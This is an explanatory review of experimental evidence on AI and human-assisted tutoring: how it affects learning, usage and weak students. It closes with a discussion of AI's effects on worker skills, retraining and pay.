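Unrestricted access to an AI tutor does not always harm learning. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* summarises a laboratory experiment in which Fischer, Rau and Rilke had 334 university students prepare for an economics exam that rewarded good results. Students with a GPT-4 tutor did 0.23 SD better than those with only the textbook. Those with access to the tutor throughout did 0.21 SD better than those who had to study alone before using it. These students had no homework to hand in, so copying an answer would have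 gained them nothing. Whether students avoid effort seems to depend on what they want from the session as well as on how the tutor behaves.

### What happens after a mistake

Oreopoulos and colleagues built a mathematics practice program called NUMI to measure what an AI tutor adds to ordinary software. They tested it in March 2026 with 6,997 pupils in grades 6 to 8, who used it for one class period in Hamilton County, the district where the Khanmigo trial took place. Each pupil watched a short video and then worked through two exercises on the same topic, the second usually harder.

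Half the pupils, chosen at random, had the AI tutor. The others saw a worked solution whenever they got a problem wrong. Some pupils, chosen in a separate random draw, had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. Each pupil was also randomly assigned one of two topics, so that a test the following week could compare the topic they had practised with one they had not.

Pupils can use NUMI's tutor without having to think of a question. Before a problem, a pupil can press a button and choose between two first steps, one of them based on a common misconception. After a mistake, the tutor leads the pupil through the solution step by step. With the three-in-a-row rule, pupils averaged 2.3 of these walkthroughs in the session, and 42 per cent also typed at least one real mathematical message.

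The AI helped pupils recover from mistakes. Among pupils working under the rule, those with the AI were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next problem right after an error. They also needed about one fewer attempt to reach another correct answer, but took nearly three minutes longer to get there. These figures cover only pupils who made mistakes, and the AI affected who made them, so the comparison is not fully randomized. The hint button also accounts for much of the advantage after the first problem.

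A week later, on the question matching the first exercise, 40.2 per cent of the pupils who had both the AI and the rule were right, against 37.0 per cent of those who had the rule alone. If the AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 15. The gain is small, but the treatment was small too, and the whole session raised scores by about five percentage points per question for pupils with neither the AI nor the rule.

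The results for all four groups make the AI look less useful. The table shows the share of pupils who got three answers right in a row on the first exercise, and the average share they got right a week later on the two questions about the practised topic. Both columns are calculated from the researchers' estimates.

| Group | Three right in a row | Practised questions right a week later |
|---|---|---|
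| No AI, no rule | 30% | 39.0% |
| AI, no rule | 28% | 37.0% |
| Rule, no AI | 58% | 37.0% |
| AI and rule | 57% | 39.2% |

Pupils with both the AI and the rule did no better on these questions than pupils with neither. The AI showed an advantage only over pupils who had the rule alone, and differences of two points could be due to chance. The group with both also had a slightly larger lead over their own scores in the unpractised topic than the other groups did, but this difference was within the margin of error. The trial is good evidence that the AI changes how pupils practise, but only weak evidence that they learn more.

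The rule nearly doubled the share of pupils who got three correct answers in a row, but it did not improve what they knew a week later. Tutoring systems commonly treat such short runs as proof that a student has mastered a skill, but in this trial they were a poor guide to what pupils remembered. The rule may also have harmed the weakest pupils most. In one of the sixth-grade topics, only 37 per cent of pupils under the rule got three in a row, so most of the group spent the whole lesson on the first exercise. The researchers did not report separate learning gains for low achievers, and acknowledge that a four-question test makes such differences hard to detect.

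### Choosing the next problem

In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), including Hamsa and Osbert Bastani, gave every student the same chatbot and varied only the order of the practice problems. The 1,047 students came from ten high schools in Taipei and had signed up for a five-month Python programming course. The chatbot avoided giving answers until a student had made a substantial effort. Half the students worked through each module from easy problems to hard ones. For the other half, an algorithm chose the next problem's difficulty from four levels.

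Older methods of estimating mastery work badly for programming. Beginners rarely write a correct program on the first try, often because of a typing slip, so Bayesian knowledge tracing would estimate that they never master anything. Chung and colleagues had a language model judge how many of a student's attempts were serious, and whether the student was asking the chatbot for explanations or for answers. The algorithm uses these judgments to estimate the student's starting level, learning speed and "mastery ceiling", the level the student would reach after solving every problem in the module. It then simulates many possible sequences of problems and assigns the first problem from the best one. The ceiling is a guess about one module of one course, and the software revises it whenever the student does something new.

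At the end of the course, the students took a written exam in person, without digital devices. Those with the personalized order scored 0.15 SD higher, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 56th. The analysis covers 770 students and excludes those who dropped out, were flagged for cheating or took a version of the course that was not comparable. Dropout was similar in the two groups.

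Beginners gained 0.215 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Students in less selective schools gained 0.17 SD, and those in more selective schools 0.04 SD. In Sierra Leone and Nigeria, by contrast, stronger students gained more. The subgroup estimates are imprecise, though, and the differences between them could be due to chance.

The two halves of the class solved about the same number of problems, but The Hechinger Report says that students who got problems in a personalized order practised for about an hour per module, and the others for half an hour or less. Chung and colleagues calculate that time and persistence account for nearly all of the gain, but caution that they did not assign either at random. In John Carroll's terms, the software got students to spend more of the time they needed to learn. It also led them to ask the chatbot for more explanations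 and fewer answers, although both groups had the same chatbot.

This suggests that the choice of problem may matter more than the quality of the explanation. A chatbot can explain only what a student asks about, and Chung points out in the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* that a learner often doesn't know what to ask. A well-chosen problem doesn't depend on students knowing their own gaps. There is also some evidence that explanations are no longer the weak point of AI tutoring. *StudentBench* (2026) found that people preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, made equivalent gains with AI and human tutors.

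Even so, every student in the Taiwanese trial had the chatbot, so nobody knows whether the order of problems would have helped as much without it. The trial also did not compare the algorithm with older adaptive software. The evidence that the language model's judgements improved the choice of problems comes from simulations.

### A university assistant that few students opened

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst result, from a trial with 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. The trial randomly assigned some of 30 instructors to offer their classes an AI assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on course materials the instructor had selected. Among sections of the same course, students with access finished with grades 0.37 SD lower, which would move an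 average student to the 36th percentile. Across all the courses, the loss was 0.29 SD and less certain.

Liu and colleagues think the assistant displaced other coursework. Students with access were active on the course website on fewer days, and their participation in discussions, assignments and quizzes was 0.90 SD lower. Students who used the assistant were more likely than their classmates to report asking instructors fewer questions. Handing in less work can easily lower a grade, though asking a chatbot about a deadline instead of looking it up does no harm.

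Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, finds the result hard to believe. Bartanen, a professor of education, points out that only about 15 per cent of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and that about 40 per cent of those did so in just one session. If the assistant harmed only the students who used it, the effect on them would have to be

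*0.37 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD*

which is enough to take an average student into the bottom 1 per cent. A few questions to a chatbot can't do that. Access could have affected the other 85 per cent in some indirect way, but ordinary differences between instructors are another possible cause. There were only 30 of them, and a few strict markers in one group could shift the average a good deal.

The trial also tested very little tutoring. The assistant gave direct answers unless the instructor switched it to a mode that guides students, and only two instructors ended the term with that mode on. Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, reports that the university is still holding off on a wider release. Waiting is sensible, though the low use is a better reason than the estimated harm.

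Other university trials suggest that how instructors set up the AI matters. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), classes with AI tools that their own instructors had designed gained 0.32 SD, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams. The plausible range is wide, from 0.06 to 0.59 SD, and part of the gain may come from other changes instructors made when redesigning their courses. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) kept the tool the same across groups in an econometrics course. Encouraging students to use the course's AI assistant did not raise their midterm scores, but teaching them how to learn with it raised final-exam scores by 0.21 SD and the pass rate by 12 percentage points.

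### How the effects reach weak students

Avoiding effort is probably the greatest danger for students who are behind, because a correct answer is more valuable to someone who can't produce one. In the proof course, students with less confidence in their ability used the chatbot more, and heavier chatbot use was associated with lower midterm scores. These students also made more use of the program that marked errors in their own drafts, and heavier use of that program was associated with higher final exam scores. Struggling students ask for more help whether or not it works, so neither pattern proves cause and effect. But it is plausible that the two tools affect learning differently, because students have to write a proof before the program can mark its errors.

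At Maryland, students with the lowest high-school grades were generally the most likely to open the assistant. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large among students whose parents had not gone to university, but the doubts about the main result also apply to this estimate.

NUMI was poorly suited to pupils who lacked an earlier skill, because its walkthroughs covered problems from their own grade and it did not send them back to earlier topics. In principle, weak students have the most to gain from a tutor that turns mistakes into practice, because they make the most mistakes.

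Matching the difficulty to the learner is the most promising of the three mechanisms for these students because it does not require them to ask good questions, and Mindspark produced large gains in Delhi by giving students work several grades below the one they were enrolled in. The Taiwanese algorithm adjusted difficulty over a much narrower range, within a single module, and its beginners were new to Python but not poor at school. The Taiwanese students had volunteered for a course that could help them get into university. The Hechinger Report notes that many had highly educated parents, and doubts whether the method would work as well with less motivated students who are behind.

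In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), access to AI during a study session raised college students' test scores by about a quarter as much as the session itself did. The gains were in the middle of the score range, and scores at the top and bottom changed little. The average effect across 14 other experiments was 0.19 SD. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) compares the Maryland trial with a more promising study, in which a little math practice with AI might have helped struggling middle schoolers.

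None of the trials in Turkey, Tennessee, Taiwan and Maryland recruited students for being far behind, or tested them again months after the AI was removed. No trial has given students problems from several grades below their own and varied only whether they also had an AI tutor that responds to mistakes. Such gaps are common in this research. Of the 88 studies of language-model tutors that Adak and colleagues examined, only nine measured results for a tutor that estimated what the learner knew and used the estimate to choose its next step according to an explicit teaching strategy.

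## Who uses the tutor, and what a human helper changes

In most of the trials that found gains, someone scheduled the sessions and made sure students practised. When schools simply buy a licence, students usually use the same software far less, and those who are behind often use it least. Several research teams have tried to fix this by adding a human helper.

### The 5 percent problem

In 2024 Laurence Holt, who advises the American education organisation XQ Institute, complained in Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem* that makers of practice software advertise gains for "students who used the program as recommended". Khan Academy's study of 99 American school districts reported an effect of 0.26 SD for students who practised for at least the recommended 30 minutes a week, but only 4.7 per cent of students did so. Studies of the rival programs DreamBox, i-Ready and IXL reported effects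 of 0.14 to 0.22 SD for students who followed the recommendations, and according to Holt a similarly low share of students did.

A school that expects a gain of 0.26 SD from these figures will be disappointed for two reasons. Suppose a district gives a program to 1,000 students and 50 of them practise as recommended. These 50 are keener on mathematics than the others and would have gained 0.16 SD more over the year without any software. The program adds 0.10 SD to their scores and nothing to the scores of the other 950, who hardly open it. Then

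*gap between the 50 and the rest = 0.16 + 0.10 = 0.26 SD*

*average effect on all 1,000 students = 0.10 × 50 ÷ 1,000 = 0.005 SD*

If a brochure compared the 50 with the rest, its estimate would be more than twice the software's actual effect on the keen students and about 50 times its effect on the district.

Adjusting for earlier test scores removes only part of this bias, because two students with the same score last year may put in different amounts of effort this year. Khan Academy (2023) conceded that one of its usage studies, which adjusted for earlier achievement and reading ability, gave "only weak causal evidence".

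Better-off students are not always the heaviest users. In Washington, DC, students who used the mathematics program Zearn most were more likely to be white or Asian and to live in high-income areas, but Holt notes that the Khan Academy study found no particular pattern across student groups.

### What an hour of practice is worth

In *Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (2026), Taryn Eames and colleagues avoided comparing keen students with reluctant ones. They followed over 200,000 American students for three years, in districts that had licensed a Khan Academy program, and used the fact that the same teacher's classes practised more in some years than in others. Yamkovenko, one of the researchers, explains in *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms* that they measured each student's practice by the average for the student's classmates, leaving out the student's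 own, so that a motivated child who practises every evening and scores well doesn't make the software look more effective than it is.

Teachers who used Khan Academy more in a given year might also have taught better that year. The researchers checked whether reading scores rose along with mathematics practice, which would have suggested better teaching in general, and found no link. They could not rule out other changes to the mathematics lessons. Two of the researchers, including Yamkovenko, work for Khan Academy.

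Eames and colleagues estimate that a class that practises for 6.6 hours a year, or about 11 minutes a week, gains 0.031 SD more than a class that doesn't practise. The gain rises roughly in line with the hours, to a projected 0.085 SD at 30 minutes a week. So the 95 per cent do gain, but very little. At 0.031 SD a year, a student would need 14 years to gain the 0.44 SD between the 10th and 20th percentiles, and at 0.085 SD about five, if every gain lasted. The records stop at around 30 hours a year, so they don't cover the effect of a few hundred hours.

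Higher-achieving students gained most, partly because they practised more and got through more skills. In Stanford University's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* (2026), co-author Emma Brunskill, who sits on a Khan Academy advisory board, says the gains were more equal when the researchers measured practice by skills mastered instead of hours. Weaker students seem to gain less from an hour mainly because they master fewer skills in it.

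We would expect this from practice records even if everyone learned at the same rate, because a student who starts lower needs about three times as many attempts to master a skill. Brunskill recommends that teachers track students' progress through the program rather than their minutes on it. That seems right, but a weak student needs more minutes to make the same progress.

### Pupils who never logged on

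Young children given an AI reading tutor used it even less than the Khan Academy students used theirs. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomized trials of the same platform, which gave pupils stories to read, individual instruction and feedback. One trial involved 174 pupils in after-school programmes and the other 181 pupils during the school day. All were in the first five grades, and more than 80 per cent were from poor families. Staff were supposed to give them two 30-minute sessions a week.

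Of the pupils who worked alone, 39 per cent in the after-school trial and 47 per cent in the school-day trial never used the platform. Average use was 2.2 minutes a week after school and 5.2 minutes in school, below the 30 minutes that the provider considers necessary for a benefit. In weeks when pupils logged on, they typically stayed for 13 minutes after school and 26 minutes in school. In most weeks they did not start a session, and few seem to have given up in the middle of one.

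Other pupils worked in groups of two to five with a helper, who was a member of the after-school staff in one trial and a middle-school pupil with good marks in English in the other. The helper did not teach reading. Each session began with ten minutes of conversation, followed by 15 minutes on the platform and a short discussion. Although talking took up half the session, pupils with a helper used the platform for longer, by 1.0 minute a week after school (a difference that could be due to chance) and 4.4 minutes in school. They also read 71 and 80 per cent more stories, respectively. But having a helper did not make pupils more likely to log on. The extra practice over the whole trial came to about 22 minutes in one district and 98 in the other, and reading scores did not improve.

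These trials provide almost no evidence on whether the tutor can teach reading. Robinson told Chalkbeat (*Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*) that pupils never came close to the amount of practice needed to find out. Among pupils working alone, those who logged on were more often high achievers and less often in special education, so the children a school is most likely to give up on practised least. The researchers do not know why. Staff may have given some of these children other work, which might have been better for them.

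### Someone to sit with the student

Oreopoulos, Dong and Low (2026), in *Virtual Tutoring with Computer-Assisted Learning*, tested a human helper for students who were already falling behind. Teachers in Toronto nominated pupils in grades 4 to 8 who did little of their Khan Academy work or passed few of the exercises. The researchers offered randomly chosen parents a free weekly Zoom session for their child with a volunteer university student. The volunteers watched the pupil do the exercises the teacher had set and encouraged the pupil to carry on after mistakes, but they prepared no lessons.

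In the first year, only 45 per cent of the invited pupils attended at least once. In the second, the organisers replaced several sign-up steps with one form and a standing weekly appointment, and 83 per cent did. But pupils who had started attended in only about two-fifths of weeks. Most had not dropped out, since pupils who missed a week were nearly as likely to attend the next week as those who had attended.

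In weeks with a session, pupils practised for about 60 minutes, compared with 17 in the comparison group. About 85 per cent of the extra practice happened in those weeks, so the volunteers did not get pupils to practise much more on their own, at least within a year. Averaged over everyone invited, the offer added about six hours of practice a year. Invited pupils scored 0.055 SD higher on a test of the topics they had practised, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.20, so the true effect could be nothing or a moderate gain.

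Pupils practised far more when they were supervised during the school day. In a field experiment in India, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal set aside weekly class time for supervised use of Khan Academy and monitored pupils' progress (*How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, 2026). Use rose from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week. Mathematics scores rose by almost half a standard deviation in 31 weeks, enough to move a student from the 10th percentile to about the 21st, and pupils at all levels of achievement gained.

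Pupils got about 21 hours of extra practice, so they gained roughly 0.02 SD an hour, around four times the American estimate. The supervisors probably made each hour more effective as well as adding hours. The setting may also have helped, because the Indian experiment was in 83 government boarding schools, where pupils are easier to reach at practice time than children in Toronto are on weekday evenings.

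### Sharing out a tutor's attention

A school that can afford a few tutors has to decide which pupils they should help. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles Based on Student Needs* (Gurung, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) tested one approach at an American middle school. In the autumn, pupils practised mathematics without tutors on IXL, an older kind of adaptive software. In the spring, university students tutored them over Zoom twice a week. Pupils below the median for their grade had one tutor for every four, who visited each pupil in turn for seven or eight minutes. Pupils above the median had one tutor for about ten, who waited for them to ask for help.

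Among pupils near the median, time on the software rose by 25 per cent and the number of skills mastered by 36 per cent. Growth on a standardized test rose by 61 per cent of the normal amount. Normal growth between the winter and spring tests is only three or four points, so the gain was about two points, or between 0.1 and 0.2 SD. Every group had tutors in the spring, so other changes that term may explain part of the gain.

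The researchers conclude that the visits helped narrow the gap between weaker and stronger pupils, but their evidence is weak. At the median, where pupils in the two groups were most alike, the two kinds of tutoring worked about equally well. Pupils further below the median seemed to gain more from the visits, but that pattern could easily be due to chance, and the stronger pupils increased their lead in skills mastered. An earlier study by the same team, also not randomized, found that adding human tutors raised the state test scores of students 1 SD below average by 0.15 SD but did not detectably raise the average. Gurung and colleagues also suggest that the bottom tenth may need more than a quarter of a tutor's time.

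### AI that assists the tutor

A person can also teach while the AI advises. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested this at a company whose tutors teach mathematics by text chat. The 1,013 students were in grades 3 to 6 and below grade level on their state test. The company randomly gave about half of its 783 tutors a button that suggested three replies to a student's mistake, and tutors could edit or ignore the suggestions.

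Students whose tutors had the button passed the short test at the end of a lesson 66 per cent of the time, against 62 per cent for other students. The gain was larger for students of the lowest-rated third of tutors, from 56 to 65 per cent, which brought them level with students of higher-rated tutors. Tutors with the button asked students to explain their thinking more often and gave generic praise less often.

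The students' end-of-year scores did not rise significantly. The trial was unlikely to detect a rise, because it lasted seven weeks and the same student might get a tutor with the button one day and a tutor without it the next. But even for a full year, the researchers roughly estimate a gain of only 0.024 SD, so better replies to mistakes may not add much when students get few hours of tutoring.

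*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by Google and the British company Eedi with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools. A pupil who got the first question of a topic wrong received either a pre-written hint or a chat. In some chats, a human tutor wrote every message. In others, LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, drafted the messages, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one before the pupil saw it.

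| Help after a wrong answer | Corrected the mistake on the next try | Got the first question of the next topic right |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The tutors approved 76.4 per cent of LearnLM's messages unchanged or with only one or two characters altered, often an emoji. They found five factual errors and nothing harmful among 3,617 drafts. The 5.5-percentage-point difference between LearnLM and human tutors on the next topic is uncertain, with a plausible range from −1.4 to 12.4, and it was measured with one question, which is a short test of what a pupil has learned.

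Of the tutors' edits, 44 per cent changed the pace and another 20 per cent changed the tone. Tutors usually changed the pace because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had had enough. One tutor described pupils who had found the answer and wanted to leave while the model was still asking how they got it. The pupils who most need patient questioning may also tire of it soonest.

Eedi's *Launched* describes a second trial with Google, involving 1,525 pupils in ten schools over 12 weeks, with results expected in summer 2026. The trial uses a standardized test and also examines whether the AI teaches better when it has information about the pupil. A person again checks every AI message, so neither trial can show how pupils would do with the AI alone. J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* describes another trial of Eedi, planned for 2026–27 with about 5,900 pupils, which will look at low-income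 students in particular.

### Why weak students use the software less

Students who are behind may lack the motivation to start, the habit of asking for help, or the reading and computer skills needed to use the software.

There is some evidence that students lack the skills they need to use these programs. Stacy Marple, a researcher at WestEd, told Holt about a seventh-grader whom a program told to "isolate the variable" in an equation. The girl clicked each possible answer and admitted that she did not really know what the question meant. The program gave her no way to look up "isolate". In another classroom, few students watched the explanatory videos because the program treated them as hints and deducted points. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reports that Khan Academy's program had smaller effects in districts with many English learners, where students made less progress in the same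 practice time. Some tutors who used Tutor CoPilot found its suggestions "too smart" and had to simplify them.

The case for motivation is stronger for missed practice time. The Toronto volunteers had no special training, yet struggling pupils who practised for perhaps a quarter of an hour in an ordinary week practised for a full hour in weeks when a volunteer was there. They could evidently do much of the work, though a volunteer could also explain a word, so the trial doesn't rule out missing skills. In Tennessee, pupils did not message Khanmigo more when its window opened by itself, even though they no longer had to find or click anything.

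Adults also have a lot of control over how much students use these programs. A Harvard study of DreamBox, which Holt cites, found that differences in use depended more on teachers and schools than on students' preferences. Yamkovenko likewise says that students usually do not choose how long they spend on Khan Academy. When a school never sets aside time for a program, low use is poor evidence that its students are unwilling to use it.

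Motivation and timetabling therefore probably explain most of the gap in hours, while missing skills, including mathematics never learned in earlier grades, explain more of why each hour produces less learning. A friendly supervisor can help students put in more hours, but helping them learn more in each hour is harder because it takes easier exercises, plainer wording or someone who can teach.

### What a helper costs

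The trials with helpers differ most in how much practice the helper secured.

| Trial | Helper's role | Added practice per week | Effect on test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson and colleagues, after school | Encouraged groups of two to five | 1 minute | None detected |
| Robinson and colleagues, in school | Encouraged groups of two to five | 4 minutes | None detected |
| Gurung and colleagues, near the median | Visited pupils online, or waited for questions | About 8 minutes | 0.1 to 0.2 SD, without a comparison group |
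| Oreopoulos, Dong and Low | Watched one pupil practise online at home | 10 minutes | 0.055 SD, not clearly different from zero |
| Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal | Organised and supervised practice in class | 40 minutes | Almost 0.5 SD |

For the software, the cost per student is small. For the helper, it depends mainly on how many students share one:

*cost per student = hourly pay × hours ÷ students per helper*

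At an illustrative $20 an hour for 30 hours a year, a helper costs $600 per student one-to-one, $150 in a group of four and $24 in a class of 25, not counting recruitment and training. The group of four costs ten times the $15 per pupil that Khanmigo added in Tennessee, but a small fraction of the several thousand dollars that daily tutoring cost in Chicago.

AI can help a tutor do more in the same time. Tutor CoPilot costs about $20 per tutor a year, and 82 per cent of the tutors in the first Eedi trial said the most useful thing about LearnLM was being able to support several students at once. Using volunteers, as in Toronto, saves the tutor's wage, but nobody there followed up when a session did not take place. Supervised practice in class avoids that problem and needs few extra staff, but it takes time from other lessons.

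## What better teaching would mean for work when AI can do the job too

Supervised practice, daily tutoring and software that starts from what a student already knows have all raised weak students' scores, usually by a few tenths of a standard deviation over a year. Many parents and governments want those gains because they expect them to lead to better jobs. That depends on whether employers will still pay people for those skills when AI can do much of the same work.

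### An assistant for support agents

An early workplace result was very encouraging for weak workers. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. In late 2020 and early 2021, the software firm they worked for gave many of them an assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models. Its developers had trained it on past chats, marking those from top performers. It suggested replies, which an agent could send, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant solved 15 per cent more problems an hour.

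The least skilled customer-support agents gained the most from the AI assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents by their speed, the share of problems they solved and their customers' ratings. The bottom fifth solved 36 per cent more problems an hour, up from about 1.4 to 1.9, close to the average of 2.0 before the assistant was introduced. The top fifth solved no more than before, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. New agents with the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

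The firm did not choose at random which agents got the assistant first, so the early group may have been better or worse than the rest. But the result was similar for a small pilot group that the firm had picked at random, and it was not simply due to weak performers recovering from a bad month. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a more recent experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found shorter chats and higher customer ratings, along with signs that the AI disrupted the best agents' work.

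AI has narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger workers in some studies and widened it in others. *Verified, not generated* (2026) compares the two sets of studies. The gap narrowed where the AI supplied expertise that the weaker workers lacked or did the task reliably well. It widened, or people did worse, where users had to judge which advice to follow. When small-business owners in Kenya got business advice from GPT-4, the stronger ones' results improved and the weaker ones' got worse.

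This is a warning for students who are far behind, because judging advice is hard for someone who doesn't know the subject. The bottom fifth of support agents also differed from students whom schools had written off. The firm had hired them for a job that required problem solving and clear written English, and nearly all of them wrote it well before they had any help.

### What workers can do without the assistant

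A worwho relies on an assistant may be no more skilled than before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could examine this because the assistant they studied occasionally broke down, leaving agents without suggestions. Agents who had used it for a month were hardly faster during a breakdown than before they got it, but after three months they were clearly faster. The improvement came from agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, while those who had mostly ignored them were no faster.

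This looks like learning, since agents who tried the suggested replies could see how customers reacted. But the evidence is thin, because breakdowns were rare and the researchers could measure only the length of chats during them, not whether the agent solved the problem. Agents also appeared to save more time during breakdowns than when the assistant was working. Learning alone can't explain that, so the chats during breakdowns were probably different in some way.

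Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, got a much less favourable result in a randomized experiment. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar Python library, Trio, which runs several operations at once. Half had a chatbot that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code, as InfoQ (2026) reports. The overall difference was 0.74 SD. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance.

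The researchers watched recordings of every participant's screen and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Those in three of the patterns kept thinking about the code, for example by asking conceptual questions, and averaged between 65 and 86 per cent on the quiz. Those in the other three left more of the thinking to the chatbot and averaged between 24 and 39 per cent. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, so they were not weak learners.

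The two results are compatible. Support agents used suggestions in hundreds of similar conversations over several months and saw how the customer reacted each time. The programmers were told to finish two short tasks as fast as possible, so many had little reason to read what the chatbot wrote.

In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) compares these experiments with others and finds effects in both directions. In trials totaling 1,222 people, those who had AI help did about 0.42 standard deviations worse once it was gone, and most of the harm was among people who had asked for solutions. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, students who had studied with AI still had an advantage a week later, though a smaller one. Fan adds that this gain was concentrated among students who asked the AI to explain concepts, and that those who had it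 write text for them lost their gains.

The best result in Fan's comparison came from a trial in which 968 participants practised responding to people with empathy while the AI only assessed their attempts and advised them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures. An employer who wants workers to become more skilled could set up its AI this way, but one who only wants the work done has little reason to.

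### Retraining and who gets in

When workers lose their jobs, governments usually offer retraining. Jacobs, in *AI & the Retraining Challenge*, reviews eighty years of American federal programmes and finds little evidence that they helped. In a 2019 evaluation of the main programme, one-to-one career counselling raised people's employment and earnings, but the training did not. A 2012 evaluation found that people who retrained after losing their jobs to foreign competition were less likely to have a job over the next two years than similar people who did not retrain, perhaps because they were in class when they could have been looking for work.

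*The Benefits and Costs of JTPA Title II-A Programs* (Bloom, Orr and colleagues, 1997) evaluated a randomized trial of more than 20,000 people between 1987 and 1992. It found modest earnings gains for adults but none for young people who had left school, a group that includes many whom schools had given up on. Jacobs also reports that the trial found no significant gain, which is too pessimistic given the results for adults.

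These programmes are a weak test of what good teaching could do. The government spends around $500 million a year on about 200,000 training vouchers, or roughly $2,500 each, less than a year of daily tutoring cost in Chicago. About 40 per cent of trainees prepare for low-paid jobs such as nursing assistant, which typically pays under $25,000 a year, so even a trainee who learns everything on such a course will not earn much more.

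Programmes that train people for particular jobs in one industry do much better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth, Hendra and Schaberg, 2022) examines randomized trials of these programmes, which serve low-wage workers. Earnings rose by 12 to 34 per cent after training, mainly because people moved into better-paid industries and occupations, and the gains lasted.

But applicants to these programmes usually have to pass reading and mathematics tests and convince staff that they are motivated, and the trials randomized only people who passed this screening. We therefore know that the training helps poor people with reasonable basic skills, but not whether it would help those who failed the tests. The evidence on the Navy's Digital Tutor has the same limitation, because its trainees had all met the Navy's aptitude standard.

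The entry tests give tutors a concrete target. An applicant who narrowly fails the mathematics test might pass after a few dozen hours of practice and get into training with a proven effect on pay. Someone who reads like a seven-year-old would need far longer. Applicants who got in after tutoring might gain less from the course than those who passed without help, because the tests may pick out people who learn quickly. These trials also took place before employers could give the same jobs to a language model.

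### Teaching a task and doing it

A tutor has to recognise a correct solution, explain the steps and produce examples, and a system that can do all this can often do the task as well. For example, a language model that can teach a student to write a complaint letter can also write the letter in seconds. Older tutoring software could already solve the equations it set, but a person still had to decide which equation the problem called for. Language models can now often do that too.

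AI that helps a worker can be close to AI that replaces one. The support assistant made suggestions to an agent, who decided what to send. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that a firm whose novices become more productive might hire more of them or look for AI to replace them. They had no data on wages or the firm's later hiring.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in an October 2025 paper of the same name, tests what AI can do without a worker. They gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects, though newer models have done much better.

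Even a high score on the index would not mean that AI could do the same share of jobs. The index covers self-contained projects that people can do remotely on a computer, and leaves out physical work and jobs that depend on knowing a particular client or colleague for years. As long as agents fail some of the projects, someone also has to check their work.

Programming gives an idea of how fast AI is improving. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay about the dangers of AI, Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, writes that in two years models went from barely completing a line of code to writing almost all the code for some engineers.

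Training is most likely to be worthwhile in work that AI can teach better than it can do. An AI tutor can explain how to wire a fuse box but can't yet fit one in an old house. Such work currently pays well. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* that construction workers on data centres earn about $81,800 a year, roughly a third more than on other sites, and that the United States will need some 300,000 more electricians over the next decade. Apprentice electricians have to read regulations and calculate loads, so the basic reading and arithmetic that tutoring can improve would help them. Some people also prefer to deal with a human, and some decisions need a legally responsible person.

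Nobody knows how long these jobs will last. Amodei argues that AI will speed up the development of robots and then control them. He is less sure about work that benefits from a human touch, but points out that many people already find AI more patient than a therapist.

### Expertise and pay

Autor and Thompson argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that automation's effect on a job depends on which tasks the machine takes over. They compare two kinds of clerk whose work computers changed over the past forty years. Software took over accounting clerks' simpler tasks, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and left the difficult problems. Fewer people could do the job, so employment fell by 32 per cent and wages rose by 39 per cent. For inventory clerks, scanners and software took over the pricing and tracking that had required training, and left tasks such as counting and stocking. More people could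 do the job, so employment rose by 175 per cent and wages fell by 13 per cent.

The economists found this pattern across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They used how specialised the words in a job's task descriptions are to estimate how much expertise it requires. Jobs one standard deviation higher on this measure paid 16 to 31 per cent more, even among workers with the same education.

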